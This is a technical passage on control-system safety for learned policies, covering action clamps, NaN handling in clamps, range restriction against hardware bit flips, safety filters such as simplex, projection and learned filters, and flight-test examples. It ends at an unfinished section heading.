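The limit in the output layer is the easiest to overlook because it takes effect gradually. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that tanh turns inputs of 3, 4 and 5 into nearly identical outputs, all above 0.99. The paper's policy also clips the input to tanh, so the network applies two limits in series.

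Tanh produces an action of 0.3 from an input of about 0.31. If a fault makes that input ten times larger, tanh returns 0.996. This value is within the limits, so no later clamp changes it, and the raw action in the log looks like an ordinary strong command. Inverting tanh could in principle recover the input, but in 32-bit arithmetic this fails for inputs above about 9, where the output rounds to exactly 1.

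A torque limit in the motor driver can hide whether the action was clamped earlier. Suppose the driver limits the waist motor to 25 newton-metres. For an upright trunk at rest, the starting torque is 30 times the applied action, so every action above 0.83 produces 25 newton-metres. An engineer who sees only the torque can't tell whether the network's output was 0.9, which the action clamp leaves alone, or 3, which it reduces.

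When several clamps act on the same quantity, the tightest limits determine the result, and the wider ones could be missing without anyone noticing. The half-range clamp that Gou and Lu planted in their Pendulum runs was a fault of this kind. Identifying which clamp acted requires each one to record its input and output, or at least set a flag when the two differ.

### Not-a-number values

A clamp always turns an infinite number into a valid limit, since infinity is greater than 1. What happens to NaN depends on how the programmer wrote the clamp. NaN can arise when software normalises a sensor reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. If the reading has never changed, this may divide zero by zero.

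Every test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write a clamp as three cases:

1. If the number is above the upper limit, return the upper limit.
2. If it is below the lower limit, return the lower limit.
3. Otherwise, return the number.

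If the action is NaN, the clamp's first two comparisons are both false, so the third case returns NaN, which a later check can still detect.

A clamp built on minimum and maximum functions may behave differently. Python's built-in `min` starts with its first argument and replaces it only if a later one is smaller. For a raw action `a` equal to NaN, the order of the arguments therefore matters:

| Python expression | Calculation | Applied action |
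|---|---|---|
| `max(min(a, 1), -1)` | `min` keeps NaN, then `max` keeps NaN | NaN |
| `max(-1, min(1, a))` | `min` keeps 1, then `max` returns 1 | 1, a full lean to the right |
| `min(1, max(-1, a))` | `max` keeps -1, then `min` returns -1 | -1, a full lean to the left |

All three expressions give the same result for every ordinary number, so a test with ordinary numbers would not reveal the difference. In NumPy, Python's main numerical library, `clip` and `minimum` pass NaN on, while `fmin` returns the other number, as do the C functions `fmin` and `fmax`.

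Two clamps in series can combine these behaviours. Suppose the action clamp passes NaN to a motor driver written in C, so the target angle and torque are both NaN. If the driver computes `fmax(fmin(torque, 25), -25)`, `fmin` returns 25 and the motor applies full torque.

The software should therefore test for NaN and infinity before the first clamp. A range check written as "raise an error if the action is below -1 or above 1" accepts NaN, because both comparisons are false. The check catches NaN if it is written as "raise an error unless the action is at least -1 and at most 1".

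### Limits inside a network

The strongest evidence for clamping comes from limiting the values inside a network. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a tool that protects networks against bit flips during a calculation. Before deployment, Ranger runs about 20% of the training data through the network and records the largest value in each activation layer, which sets how strongly each unit responds. It then inserts clamps that keep later values within those limits.

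A clamp's position affects how much of an error it removes. In one example, the first activation layer's outputs never exceed 10 and the second's never exceed 1,000. A fault in the pooling operation between them turns a 2 into 1,026. A clamp at the second layer reduces this only to 1,000, which is still far too large. But pooling selects the largest of several outputs from the first layer, so its correct result can't exceed 10 either. Clamping the pooling result to 10 reduces the error from 1,024 to 8, which later layers can often absorb.

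Chen and colleagues tested Ranger with two to five simultaneous bit flips in two image classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. The share of corrupted outcomes fell from 47.55% to 0.87% in the classifiers and from 58.38% to 6.97% in the driving networks.

The classifiers gained more because they only have to rank their answers correctly. If "stop sign" scores 9 and "yield sign" scores 5, a fault that raises the second score to 8 does not change the answer. A steering network outputs the angle itself, so any remaining error changes the steering angle. The test was also lenient, counting an angle as corrupted only if it was off by more than a threshold. It averaged the results for thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees, so an error of 10 degrees never counted.

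Tighter limits offer more protection but interfere with normal operation. For a retrained version of one driving network, Chen and colleagues lowered the limits from the largest values in the sample to the 99.9th percentile. With single bit flips, the share of steering errors above 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. But without faults, the average steering error rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, and it reached 4.88 degrees when the limits were set at the 98th percentile.

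An action clamp lacks two of Ranger's advantages. Ranger takes its limits from the values the network normally produces, while an action's limits usually come from the machine. Ranger also acts early enough for later layers to absorb the remaining error, whereas an action clamp acts after the last layer. Chen and colleagues left out each network's last layer because limiting its values did not prevent corrupted outcomes.

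Some networks limit their values by design, using bounded activation functions such as tanh. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks these above ReLU, which passes any positive number unchanged, for resistance to large bit errors. But Chen and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with tanh prevented far fewer corrupted outcomes than Ranger did, since a fault can also occur after the tanh.

Ranger's benefit depends on how the network stores its numbers. A flipped exponent bit can turn a 32-bit number into something like 10³⁸, which a clamp greatly reduces. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so a flip usually produces another plausible number. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) compared several defences on networks with 8-bit weights that predicted quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of jet engines.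 Over a wide range of damage, the median excess error was 99% of the unprotected level with Ranger, 100% with a similar clipping method, and 72% with the paper's own method, which rebuilds damaged weights from intact ones.

Classifiers lose the benefit too if all their arithmetic uses 8-bit integers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that Ranger made no difference to six image classifiers when an attacker chose which bits to flip. Ranger's limits were the ends of the 8-bit range, and each layer already kept its output within that range. A policy that outputs joint commands is more like the steering networks and the house-price predictor than an image classifier, so large gains from internal limits are most likely if the policy uses 32-bit numbers.

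Limits can also keep a faulty training run going. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits while training small language models. Gradient clipping, which scales down any update signal above a set size, prevented a single extreme value from halting training, but the corruption persisted. With clipping on, the smallest model finished with a loss of 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. If the gradient's size became infinite, clipping divided by infinity and produced a gradient of zero, which is a valid number but means the model learns nothing from that batch.

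### The share of clamped actions as an alarm

If clamps respond to abnormal values, more frequent clamping could serve as an alarm. This works well inside an image classifier. Geissler and colleagues flipped single bits in the stored weights of ResNet-50, choosing only sign and exponent bits because the others had no relevant effect. An internal value exceeded its limit in 1.9% of cases, and the network misclassified the image in 98% of those. When every value stayed within its limits, it misclassified the image in only about 1 in 20,000 cases.

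The alarm is so accurate partly because the limits are never reached in normal use. Geissler and colleagues set these limits from the training images and confirmed that no fault-free test image exceeded them. A control policy, by contrast, often reaches its action limits when nothing is wrong.

Suppose first that the correct commands for the waist joint are spread evenly between -0.8 and 0.8, so a healthy policy would never trigger the clamp. The table shows the share of commands that the clamp would change under different faults.

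| Fault | Share of commands clamped |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Commands ten times too large | 87.5% |
| Commands twice too large | 37.5% |
| Commands 20% too large | 0% |
| Commands ten times too small | 0% |
| Reversed sign | 0% |
| Commands one step late | 0% |

The alarm detects large scaling errors within a few steps, long before they could show up in a delayed reward, but it misses every fault whose results stay in range, including the reversed sign that makes the robot fall.

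Treating clamping as a sign of error also causes false alarms. He, Zhou and colleagues trained a policy to walk with a simulated pair of legs driven by 80 muscles. It earned a high return, yet 89% of its muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. Random exploration only partly explains this. For 82% of the commands, the mean of the policy's normal distribution was itself outside the permitted range, so the clamp would have acted on them even without the randomness.

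The share of actions near a limit also depends on details of training. When He, Zhou and colleagues replaced the clamp with tanh, three versions of the policy put 71%, 30% and 19% of their commands near a limit. The versions differed only in whether and how training rewarded randomness in the actions. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two methods trained a simulated humanoid to cross the same maze. One policy had 0.7% of its action components near the limits and the other had 92.3%, so no single threshold for this share would suit both.

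The share of values clamped also depends on whether it counts individual numbers or steps. In the tanh version with the most commands near a limit, another clamp restricted the numbers before tanh to between -10 and 10. It changed 3.9% of these numbers, but because each step had 80 of them, one per muscle, it changed at least one on 95.9% of the steps. An alarm that counted those steps would have sounded almost constantly, even though the clamp changed no muscle command by more than about 0.000000002. The changes were this small because tanh of 10 is already within a few billionths of 1.

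A better alarm would measure how far the raw action exceeds the limit, separately for each joint, and compare this with recordings of the same policy when it worked well. If the limit is 1, a count of clamped actions treats raw actions of 1.01 and 30 alike, although one exceeds the limit by 0.01 and the other by 29. The alarm should also detect decreases, because a policy that normally uses full force will stop reaching its limits if its commands suddenly become ten times too small.

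The "clip fraction" that programs training with PPO commonly report refers to a limit on how much one update can change the policy, and does not count clamped actions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends inspecting the clip fraction and the action statistics, and warns that PPO's clipping is not a safety filter.

### When full force is the right command

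In many tasks, the best policy uses full force most of the time. The fastest way to move a cart from one spot to another is to push as hard as the motor allows and then brake just as hard. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use a result from control theory to explain why policies learn it. Suppose an action a affects how fast the state changes in direct proportion to its size. At each moment, the best action is then the one that maximises

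k × a − c(a)

where k is the benefit of pushing slightly harder in the positive direction, and c(a) is the cost of the action. If k is 0.4, the result depends on the cost:

- With no cost, the expression is 0.4a, which is largest at a = 1. Any positive k gives full force in one direction, and any negative k gives full force in the other.
- With a cost of |a|, the best action is 0, because pushing costs more than it gains. Once k exceeds 1, the best action jumps to full force.
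- With a cost of a², the best action is 0.2, a moderate command.

Many simulated benchmarks do not penalize the use of force. Seyde and colleagues used four algorithms to train policies that could send each motor only its two extreme commands. In most tasks, these policies performed about as well as unrestricted ones. The unrestricted policies also learned to use mostly extreme commands, particularly in tasks with a walking figure, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. On such tasks, an alarm triggered by clamping or by commands near the limits would sound throughout normal operation.

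The right amount of force can also change within an episode. In a task that required swinging a pole upright on a cart and balancing it, the policies used full force at first and almost none once the pole was balanced. An alarm with one threshold for the whole episode would either sound during every swing-up or miss excessive force during balancing. Penalizing force reduces extreme commands, but Seyde and colleagues found that it can also discourage the exploration needed for training.

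If a scaling error makes commands ten times too large, clamping turns nearly every action into full force in the intended direction. Seyde and colleagues trained two-valued policies to imitate ordinary ones, and the imitators did well in every task except the humanoid. A tenfold scaling error might therefore barely lower the score on some benchmarks. This is an inference, because a policy with a sudden fault could not adjust during training as the imitators could. On a real robot, the same fault would waste energy and wear out the gears.

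### Clamp, reject, hold or stop

Clamping is only one way to respond to an out-of-range action. Suppose the raw action for the waist is 3, the correct command is 0.3, and the last applied action was 0.28.

| Response | Command to the waist | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | 1 | Small overshoots and tasks that need full force | The fault continues unnoticed |
| Reject and raise an error | None, until other software responds | Simulation and testing | A moving robot has no new command |
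| Hold the last command | 0.28 | A single bad value | The command becomes outdated |
| Stop | Depends on the machine | Machines that are safe at rest | A standing robot falls |

Rejection makes the fault obvious. Gou and Lu's software rejects malformed messages and never fills in a missing step. If it loses contact with a simulator, the training run stops. Stopping a simulation wastes only time, so training and testing software can reject NaN, infinities and any number far outside the policy's normal range. Rejecting every overshoot would be impractical because exploration early in training produces so many.

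Holding the last command works much better than clamping if only one value is bad. In this example, the error is 0.02, compared with 0.7 after clamping. But the held command is stale, and later range checks will accept it. If the fault lasts half a second, the robot receives the same command 25 times while its body moves.

The danger also depends on whether the command sets a target angle or a torque. With a target angle, the driver moves the trunk towards that angle and acts to hold it there, whereas a torque command keeps the trunk accelerating. A torque of 9 newton-metres would turn a trunk with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² about 64 degrees in half a second, ignoring gravity and friction.

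Stopping is safe only if the machine has a safe state to stop in. A robot arm on a bench can often brake and hold its position, but a humanoid falls if it switches off its motors. A treatment policy can stop by leaving the decision to a doctor. Geissler and colleagues assume that a system can respond to NaN and infinite values in a vehicle's image classifier by switching to another classifier, making an emergency stop or repeating the calculation. They note that frequent errors of this kind would make the system less available, even if it remained safe.

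Repeating a calculation can correct a brief hardware fault. When Altenbernd and colleagues repeated each training step that their detector flagged, the smallest model's final loss returned to 3.50, the same as without faults. A moving machine may not have time to repeat a calculation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has 33 milliseconds to process each camera image, with a network that takes 25.5 milliseconds, so running it twice would take 51. Repetition also doesn't help with a wrong setting, because the second calculation would return 3 again.

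An engineer can choose the response by how far the action exceeds the limit. If recordings of the healthy waist policy contain raw actions up to 1.4, the software can clamp values in that range and log them. A 3 or a NaN would be outside anything the policy normally produces, so the software could hold the last command for one or two steps and, if the fault continues, switch to a simple balancing program that does not use the network.

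## Which wrong actions does a safety filter stop?

A safety filter can stop a wrong action that lies well within a clamp's limits, because the filter's limits depend on the state of the machine. For example, an acceleration of 2 m/s² is ordinary for a car on an open road but dangerous for one that is about to hit a wall. A clamp with a limit above 2 m/s² allows it in both cases, but a filter that receives the car's speed and its distance from the wall can replace the command only near the wall.

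The filter's calculation doesn't depend on how the policy works. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers therefore don't need to verify the filter again each time they change the policy.

### A safe set that the machine can stay inside

A filter that only forbade collisions would intervene too late. In the tutorial's example, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, and no command can stop it in time. A filter therefore needs a smaller set of collision-free states, the *safe set*, in which some available command always keeps the machine inside the set. Control engineers call such a set *control invariant*.

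Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² at most. Its stopping distance is

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × 5)

At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to stop, and at 20 m/s it needs 40. If d is the distance from the wall in metres and v is the speed towards it in metres per second, the safe set contains every state in which

h = 10d − v² ≥ 0

At 10 m/s, h is 10 at a distance of 11 metres, 0 at 10 metres and -20 at 8 metres. From 8 metres, even immediate full braking only slows the car to 4.5 m/s before it hits the wall.

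A car can stay in its safe set by stopping. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so the tutorial suggests a circular holding pattern that is known to be clear. A spacecraft can use a safe orbit for the same purpose.

### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest kind of filter, called *simplex*, passes the raw action or replaces it completely. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give a rule that amounts to this:

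- applied action = raw action, if the predicted next state is in the safe set
- applied action = backup action, otherwise

For the car, the backup action is full braking, an acceleration of -5 m/s². Suppose the software updates the command 50 times a second, the car is moving at 10 m/s and the raw action is to accelerate at 2 m/s². In one step, the car would travel 0.2 metres and reach 10.04 m/s, and it would then need 10.08 metres to stop. The filter therefore brakes if the wall is less than 10.28 metres away. If the raw action is to coast, the threshold is 10.2 metres. A filter that checked only whether the car could stop from its current state could let it coast at 10.1 metres, leaving it 9.9 metres from the wall when it needs 10 metres to stop.

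After an intervention, the filter can return control as soon as the policy's action passes again, or keep using the backup until some condition is met, such as the car standing still. Returning control immediately interferes less with the task, but the car may alternate rapidly between braking and accelerating.

Fighter jets carry such a filter for human pilots. The tutorial describes how, in May 2016, a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

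### Moving to the nearest safe action

A *projection* filter changes the raw action only as much as safety requires:

applied action = the action u that minimises ‖u − raw action‖², among all actions that meet the safety condition in the current state

The safety condition often comes from a *control barrier function*, a function of the state that is zero or more throughout the safe set. The h of the braking example is one. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, a hazard analysis for a proposed flight test, use a condition whose simplest form is

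(rate of change of h) + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

For the car, the distance falls at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −10v − 2vu. Putting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ −5 + αh / (2v)

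The table applies this limit with α = 1 to a car moving at 10 m/s when the raw action is an acceleration of 2 m/s². The last column shows the switching filter's result for comparison.

| Distance from the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Applied action, projection | Applied action, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 200 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 m | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 m | 50 | -2.5 | -2.5 | 2 |
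| 10 m | 0 | -5 | -5 | -5 |

The projection filter intervenes earlier but more gently. A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 5, the car can coast at 10 m/s until it is 12 metres from the wall instead of 20.

At 15 metres, raw actions of -2, 0 and 5 all become -2.5. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. As with clamping, the applied action doesn't show how wrong the raw action was. If the filter is active during training, this loss of information also affects what the policy learns.

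Markgraf and colleagues also assume that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is safe too. This ensures that there is only one nearest safe action. The assumption fails for a robot arm that can pass an obstacle on either side. If the raw action points at the middle of the obstacle, safe actions on either side may be equally near, and a tiny change in the sensor readings can switch the applied action from one side to the other.

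### Simulating the backup in advance

For a car and a wall, the safe set has a short formula. For a machine with dozens of joints, nobody may be able to write one down. A *predictive filter* avoids the formula by testing one state at a time:

1. It predicts the state after one step of the raw action.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup for a fixed time, such as three seconds of full braking.
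3. It approves the raw action if the simulated machine breaks no limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

The filter approves an action only if a safe way out exists from the next state. When it rejects an action, the machine can follow the way out that the filter found one step earlier. Some predictive filters search for a safe sequence of commands instead of simulating a fixed backup. This search permits more actions but takes more computing.

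According to the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, simulation is easier to adapt to changing conditions because engineers only have to update its parameters rather than derive a new safe set. But its predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach. The filter also checks the simulated path only at separate moments, so it could miss a brief violation between checks.

A predictive filter need not switch abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands:

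applied action = (1 − λ) × raw action + λ × backup action, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h))

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path, and β sets how close to the limit the blending begins. Far from any limit, λ is almost 0 and the raw action passes nearly unchanged, but λ rises to 1 as the margin runs out, which gives the backup full control.

### Masking discrete actions

If a policy chooses from a short list of actions, the software can apply a mask that removes unsafe ones before the choice. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the mask removes the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early was a mask.

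Masking leaves less evidence than the other methods. The policy always selects a permitted action, so the count of interventions stays at zero. Only a log of the probabilities before masking would show that the policy gave the highest probability to a forbidden action.

Masks also become impractical as the number of actions grows. A robot with 53 joints and only three possible commands for each has about 10²⁵ combined actions, too many to check one by one. Hamilton and colleagues studied filters that correct an action after the policy chooses it, partly because these have fewer scaling problems.

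### What a guarantee rests on

A mathematical proof that a filter keeps a machine safe is about a model of the machine. It applies to the real machine only if the model is close enough, the state estimate is accurate, the backup can do what the proof assumes, and the code matches the mathematics.

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5. The filter still starts braking only when the wall is about 10 metres away, and the car hits it at 6.3 m/s. Designing the filter for the worst plausible road would prevent this crash, but the car would then have to start braking almost 17 metres from the wall on every dry day too.

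A safety filter can fail completely if it relies on a simplified model. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a vehicle on a line that had to stay within one metre of the centre but earned the most reward outside that zone. A barrier filter with the correct model kept the vehicle safe in every episode that began in a recoverable state. A second barrier filter, whose model assumed the vehicle could change speed instantly, kept it safe in 99.95% of those episodes with a cautious setting and in none of them with a less cautious one.

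An error in the state estimate is just as serious. If the car's sensor reads 11 metres when the true distance is 8, the filter calculates h = 10 and lets the car coast at 10 m/s. The correct value is -20, so a crash is already unavoidable. If the sensor keeps reading 3 metres too high, the filter starts braking when the car is about 7 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at more than 5 m/s, even though the filter's calculations are correct for the readings it receives. An engineer who knows the sensor can be wrong by up to 3 metres can subtract 3 from each reading, but the car will then stop too early whenever the sensor is right.

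The machine must also be able to carry out the backup's commands. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) used a standard balancing controller as the backup for an inverted pendulum and other simulated machines. Beyond a certain tilt, this controller would need more force than the motor can supply, so the pendulum's filter switches to the backup 1.9 degrees before that point. Each step of the backup is guaranteed not to move the machine further from balance, by a particular mathematical measure. This guarantee covers a simplified model of each machine near its balanced position.

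The condition for this guarantee held for three machines but failed for a drone with 12 state variables. Haroon and colleagues tested the drone anyway, and the backup never had to intervene when the best policy was flying. This is good evidence about the policy, but little evidence about whether the backup would have saved the drone.

Even a short rule can be coded incorrectly. In one of the tutorial's examples, the printed condition for using the backup has its inequality the wrong way round. A program that followed it literally would use the backup well inside the safe set and give control to the policy near the edge. The filter's position in the chain also matters, because it can't catch errors introduced after it. If the software reverses the sign of a command after the filter has approved it, a command to brake becomes a command to accelerate.

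### Safe actions that are still wrong

A safety filter enforces only the limits written into it, so any wrong action that stays within those limits passes. The table shows what the switching filter would do with a car moving towards a wall at 10 m/s.

| Wrong action | True distance | Sensor reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10.1 m | 10.1 m | The filter brakes |
| Accelerate | 30 m | 30 m | The action passes, and the filter can still brake later |
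| Stop for no reason | 30 m | 30 m | The action passes |
| Coast past the correct turning | 30 m | 30 m | The action passes |
| Coast | 8 m | 11 m | The action passes, and the car crashes |

The filter protects against some silent faults that a clamp misses. For example, if a reversed sign turns the policy's braking into acceleration before the command reaches the filter, the car may speed up at first, but the filter will stop it in time. The same fault may go unnoticed for months if it only makes the car arrive late.

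For the robot with a bag in its left hand, the result depends on the filter's limits. A filter that only prevents collisions between the robot's arm and thigh would allow a lean of -0.3, and the robot would fall. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that permits falling because its purpose is to protect a person standing nearby.

Hobbs and colleagues make a similar distinction in their hazard analysis for aircraft. They assign collisions and leaving the permitted airspace to the filter, but list other conditions, such as staying out of the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, as only desirable. They require engineers to tell the safety pilot that the filter does not protect against violations of these other conditions.

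### When the policy and the filter receive the same bad reading

A second layer of protection is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose braking is required at 8 metres but not at 11. If the true distance is 8 metres but the policy and the filter both receive 11, the policy will not brake and the filter will not correct it. The raw and applied actions are identical, so the log records no intervention.

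In the flight test proposed in the hazard analysis, a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another while a filter guards against collisions and airspace violations. The network, the filter, a separate monitor of the aircraft's flight limits, and the human pilot would all receive the same reports of the two aircraft's positions, so losing GPS or another sensor could affect all four.

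Hobbs and colleagues require each aircraft to test whether the reported values are reasonable, label bad values as invalid, and follow a contingency plan if the error is too large. A missing or absurd position would fail such a test, but one that is a few metres off would probably pass. A separate sensor for the filter offers better protection, as does the pilot's view of the other aircraft. A run-time check in addition to the filter can also reveal a mismatch between predicted and measured movement.

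### Filters that are themselves learned

Some filters are neural networks too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer in the company's driverless cars that verifies the paths proposed by the driving model. Waymo (2026) describes this layer as AI-based.

A learned filter can work on a machine even when nobody has a formula for its safe set or an accurate model of it. FAITH, which researchers at MIT and Amazon published in October 2026, learns such a filter by trial and error in simulation. The engineer supplies only a *harm function*, which is positive when the machine breaks a limit and grows with the size of the violation. For a humanoid robot near a person, the function measures how far any part of the robot has entered a protected region around that person.

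A safety critic learns to estimate Q, the lowest peak harm that the robot can still achieve after taking a given action. If Q is zero or less, a safe future still exists. A second network, the filter, adds a correction to the raw action, and a clamp keeps the sum within the permitted range. Training adjusts the filter to minimise

‖applied action − raw action‖² + λ × max(0, Q + δ)

where δ is a safety margin and λ is a weight that increases during training (unrelated to the λ in the blending formula). While a safe action exists, the filter should choose one close to the raw action. If every action leads to some harm, an ordinary projection has no answer, but this formula still favours the action with the least predicted harm.

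Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in two tasks, with 4,096 trials each. In both tasks, the robot had to follow walking commands without entering a protected region. In the second, it also received a push at the start. The table compares results with FAITH, with no filter, and with the best versions of a simple barrier filter, which corrects only the robot's walking speed and direction.

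| Filter | Safe trials, walking | Return, walking | Safe trials, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier filter, safest setting for each task | 99.95% | 2,182 | 84.52% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH was as safe as the barrier filter and lost less return. Its lead in the push task was only 38 trials out of 4,096, which chance could explain. The return in that task was lower because the robot sometimes gave up its balance to fall away from the protected region.

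Further experiments showed that the filter depends on its training. On the task with the vehicle on a line, FAITH was safe in every episode that began in a recoverable state. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum λ to a quarter, almost no episode was safe, but the average return rose from -221 to -208 because the reward was higher outside the safe zone. Someone who saw only the return would have concluded that the filter had improved. Leaving out training data from the backup policy reduced the share of safe episodes to 84% on average, with large differences between seeds.

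The researchers also ran FAITH on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person. The robot recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. They present these trials as demonstrations and report no rates of safety or harm. The robot's laser scanner updated 10 times a second and the controller 50 times, so the policy and the filter used each scan for five steps. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, the robot moves 10 centimetres between scans.

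FAITH has no formal guarantee. The proof that its method finds the best safe policy assumes a perfect filter, but the real filter depends on an estimated Q and a finite λ. The 99.95% safety rate in 4,096 simulated trials corresponds to two failures.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the model more directly. The method trains several networks to predict how the machine will move and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The filter learns to avoid both failures and uncertain regions, which shrink as the machine collects more data. In simulations of a walking figure and a cart with a pole, the method led to about a hundredth as many failures during training as established methods. It keeps a real machine safe only to the extent that the networks' predictions are accurate where they agree.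 If they all learned from the same faulty sensor, they could agree on a wrong prediction.

### Filters in use

Google uses a filter in data centre cooling, a system that changes slowly. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe a cloud-based program that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses settings for the cooling equipment. The program discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

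If the AI system violates a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules can take over the cooling, and operators can switch the AI off at any time. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30%, even though the operators restricted the system to a narrow range of settings. They do not mention a log of rejected actions. Without one, engineers could not tell a policy that rarely outputs unsafe settings from one that the checks often correct. The second check guards against errors introduced into instructions between the cloud and the building, but a faulty temperature sensor could still make both checks give the wrong result if both use it.

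The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software, has a switching filter with a human as the final backup. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet that interviewed the chief test pilot, the aircraft monitors over 200 limits. When it approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The hazard analysis lists angle of attack, airspeed, roll rate and control surface movement among the variables such a system may monitor. The permitted range is narrower than the aircraft can withstand, so the pilot has room to recover.

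AI programs first flew the X-62A in late 2022. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the project, reported no major problems but some differences from simulation (DARPA, 2023). In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) counts 21 test flights, including mock combat against a crewed F-16, and reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the combat tests. Kohler doesn't report how often the automatic safety filter intervened.

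The hazard analysis specifies that a recorder on such a flight should store the inputs and outputs of both the network and the filter, and whether the filter was active. It treats the loss of these data as a separate hazard.

In September 2024, the X-62A also flew with the blending filter of Singletary and colleagues. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration. The filter's backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations of a similar filter applied to a neural network flying a model of the X-62A, but the September flights did not test that combination.

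The filter kept the aircraft within its altitude and airspace limits in every test. The engineers clamped the acceleration command to between 0.2 and 4 g. The applied command always stayed in that range, but the aircraft itself exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. The engineers' model had assumed that the aircraft's response would never overshoot the command. The overshoot is visible because Singletary and colleagues recorded the pilot's request, the filter's command and the measured acceleration separately.

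The flights also exposed problems that the filter's limits did not cover. Near the lowest permitted altitude, the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot's commands conflicted with the filter. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the filter had no rule to prevent. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

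## What does a policy learn when its actions are corrected?

Clamps and safety filters often run during training too, where they change what the policy learns. A training algorithm evaluates each action by the return that follows it. If software corrects the action first, the return depends on the corrected action, and many raw actions lead to the same return. The policy can then keep producing raw actions that would fail without the correction and still get a high return.

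### Training with a clamp

Suppose the waist joint needs a command of 0.3, but the policy draws its raw actions from a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. About 97.7% of the draws are above 1, and the clamp cuts all of them to 1, a full lean. A draw of 2.5 therefore earns the same return as a draw of 3.5. Only the other 2.3% provide any information about what a smaller lean would do.

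PPO and A2C improve a policy by estimating a *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's parameters so that the average return rises. Each step contributes

return × slope of log p(raw action)

where p is the probability density of the raw action under the policy. For the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the slope is simply the raw action minus the mean. If the return is R, a draw of 3.5 contributes 0.5R, which pushes the mean up, and a draw of 2.5 contributes -0.5R, which pushes it down. Over many draws these contributions largely cancel, but they add noise.

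The remaining signal is very weak. If the return falls by 1 for every unit of error in the applied action, the average gradient without a clamp is about -0.99, a strong push down towards 0.3. With the clamp, it is about -0.016, or one sixtieth as strong. A policy that has drifted far outside the limits can therefore stay there for a long time.

If a full lean is the right command, the clamp lets the mean drift from 3 to 30 with almost no effect on the return. This may partly explain why the muscle-driven walker described earlier had 82% of its average commands outside the permitted range.

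### Recording the raw or the clamped action

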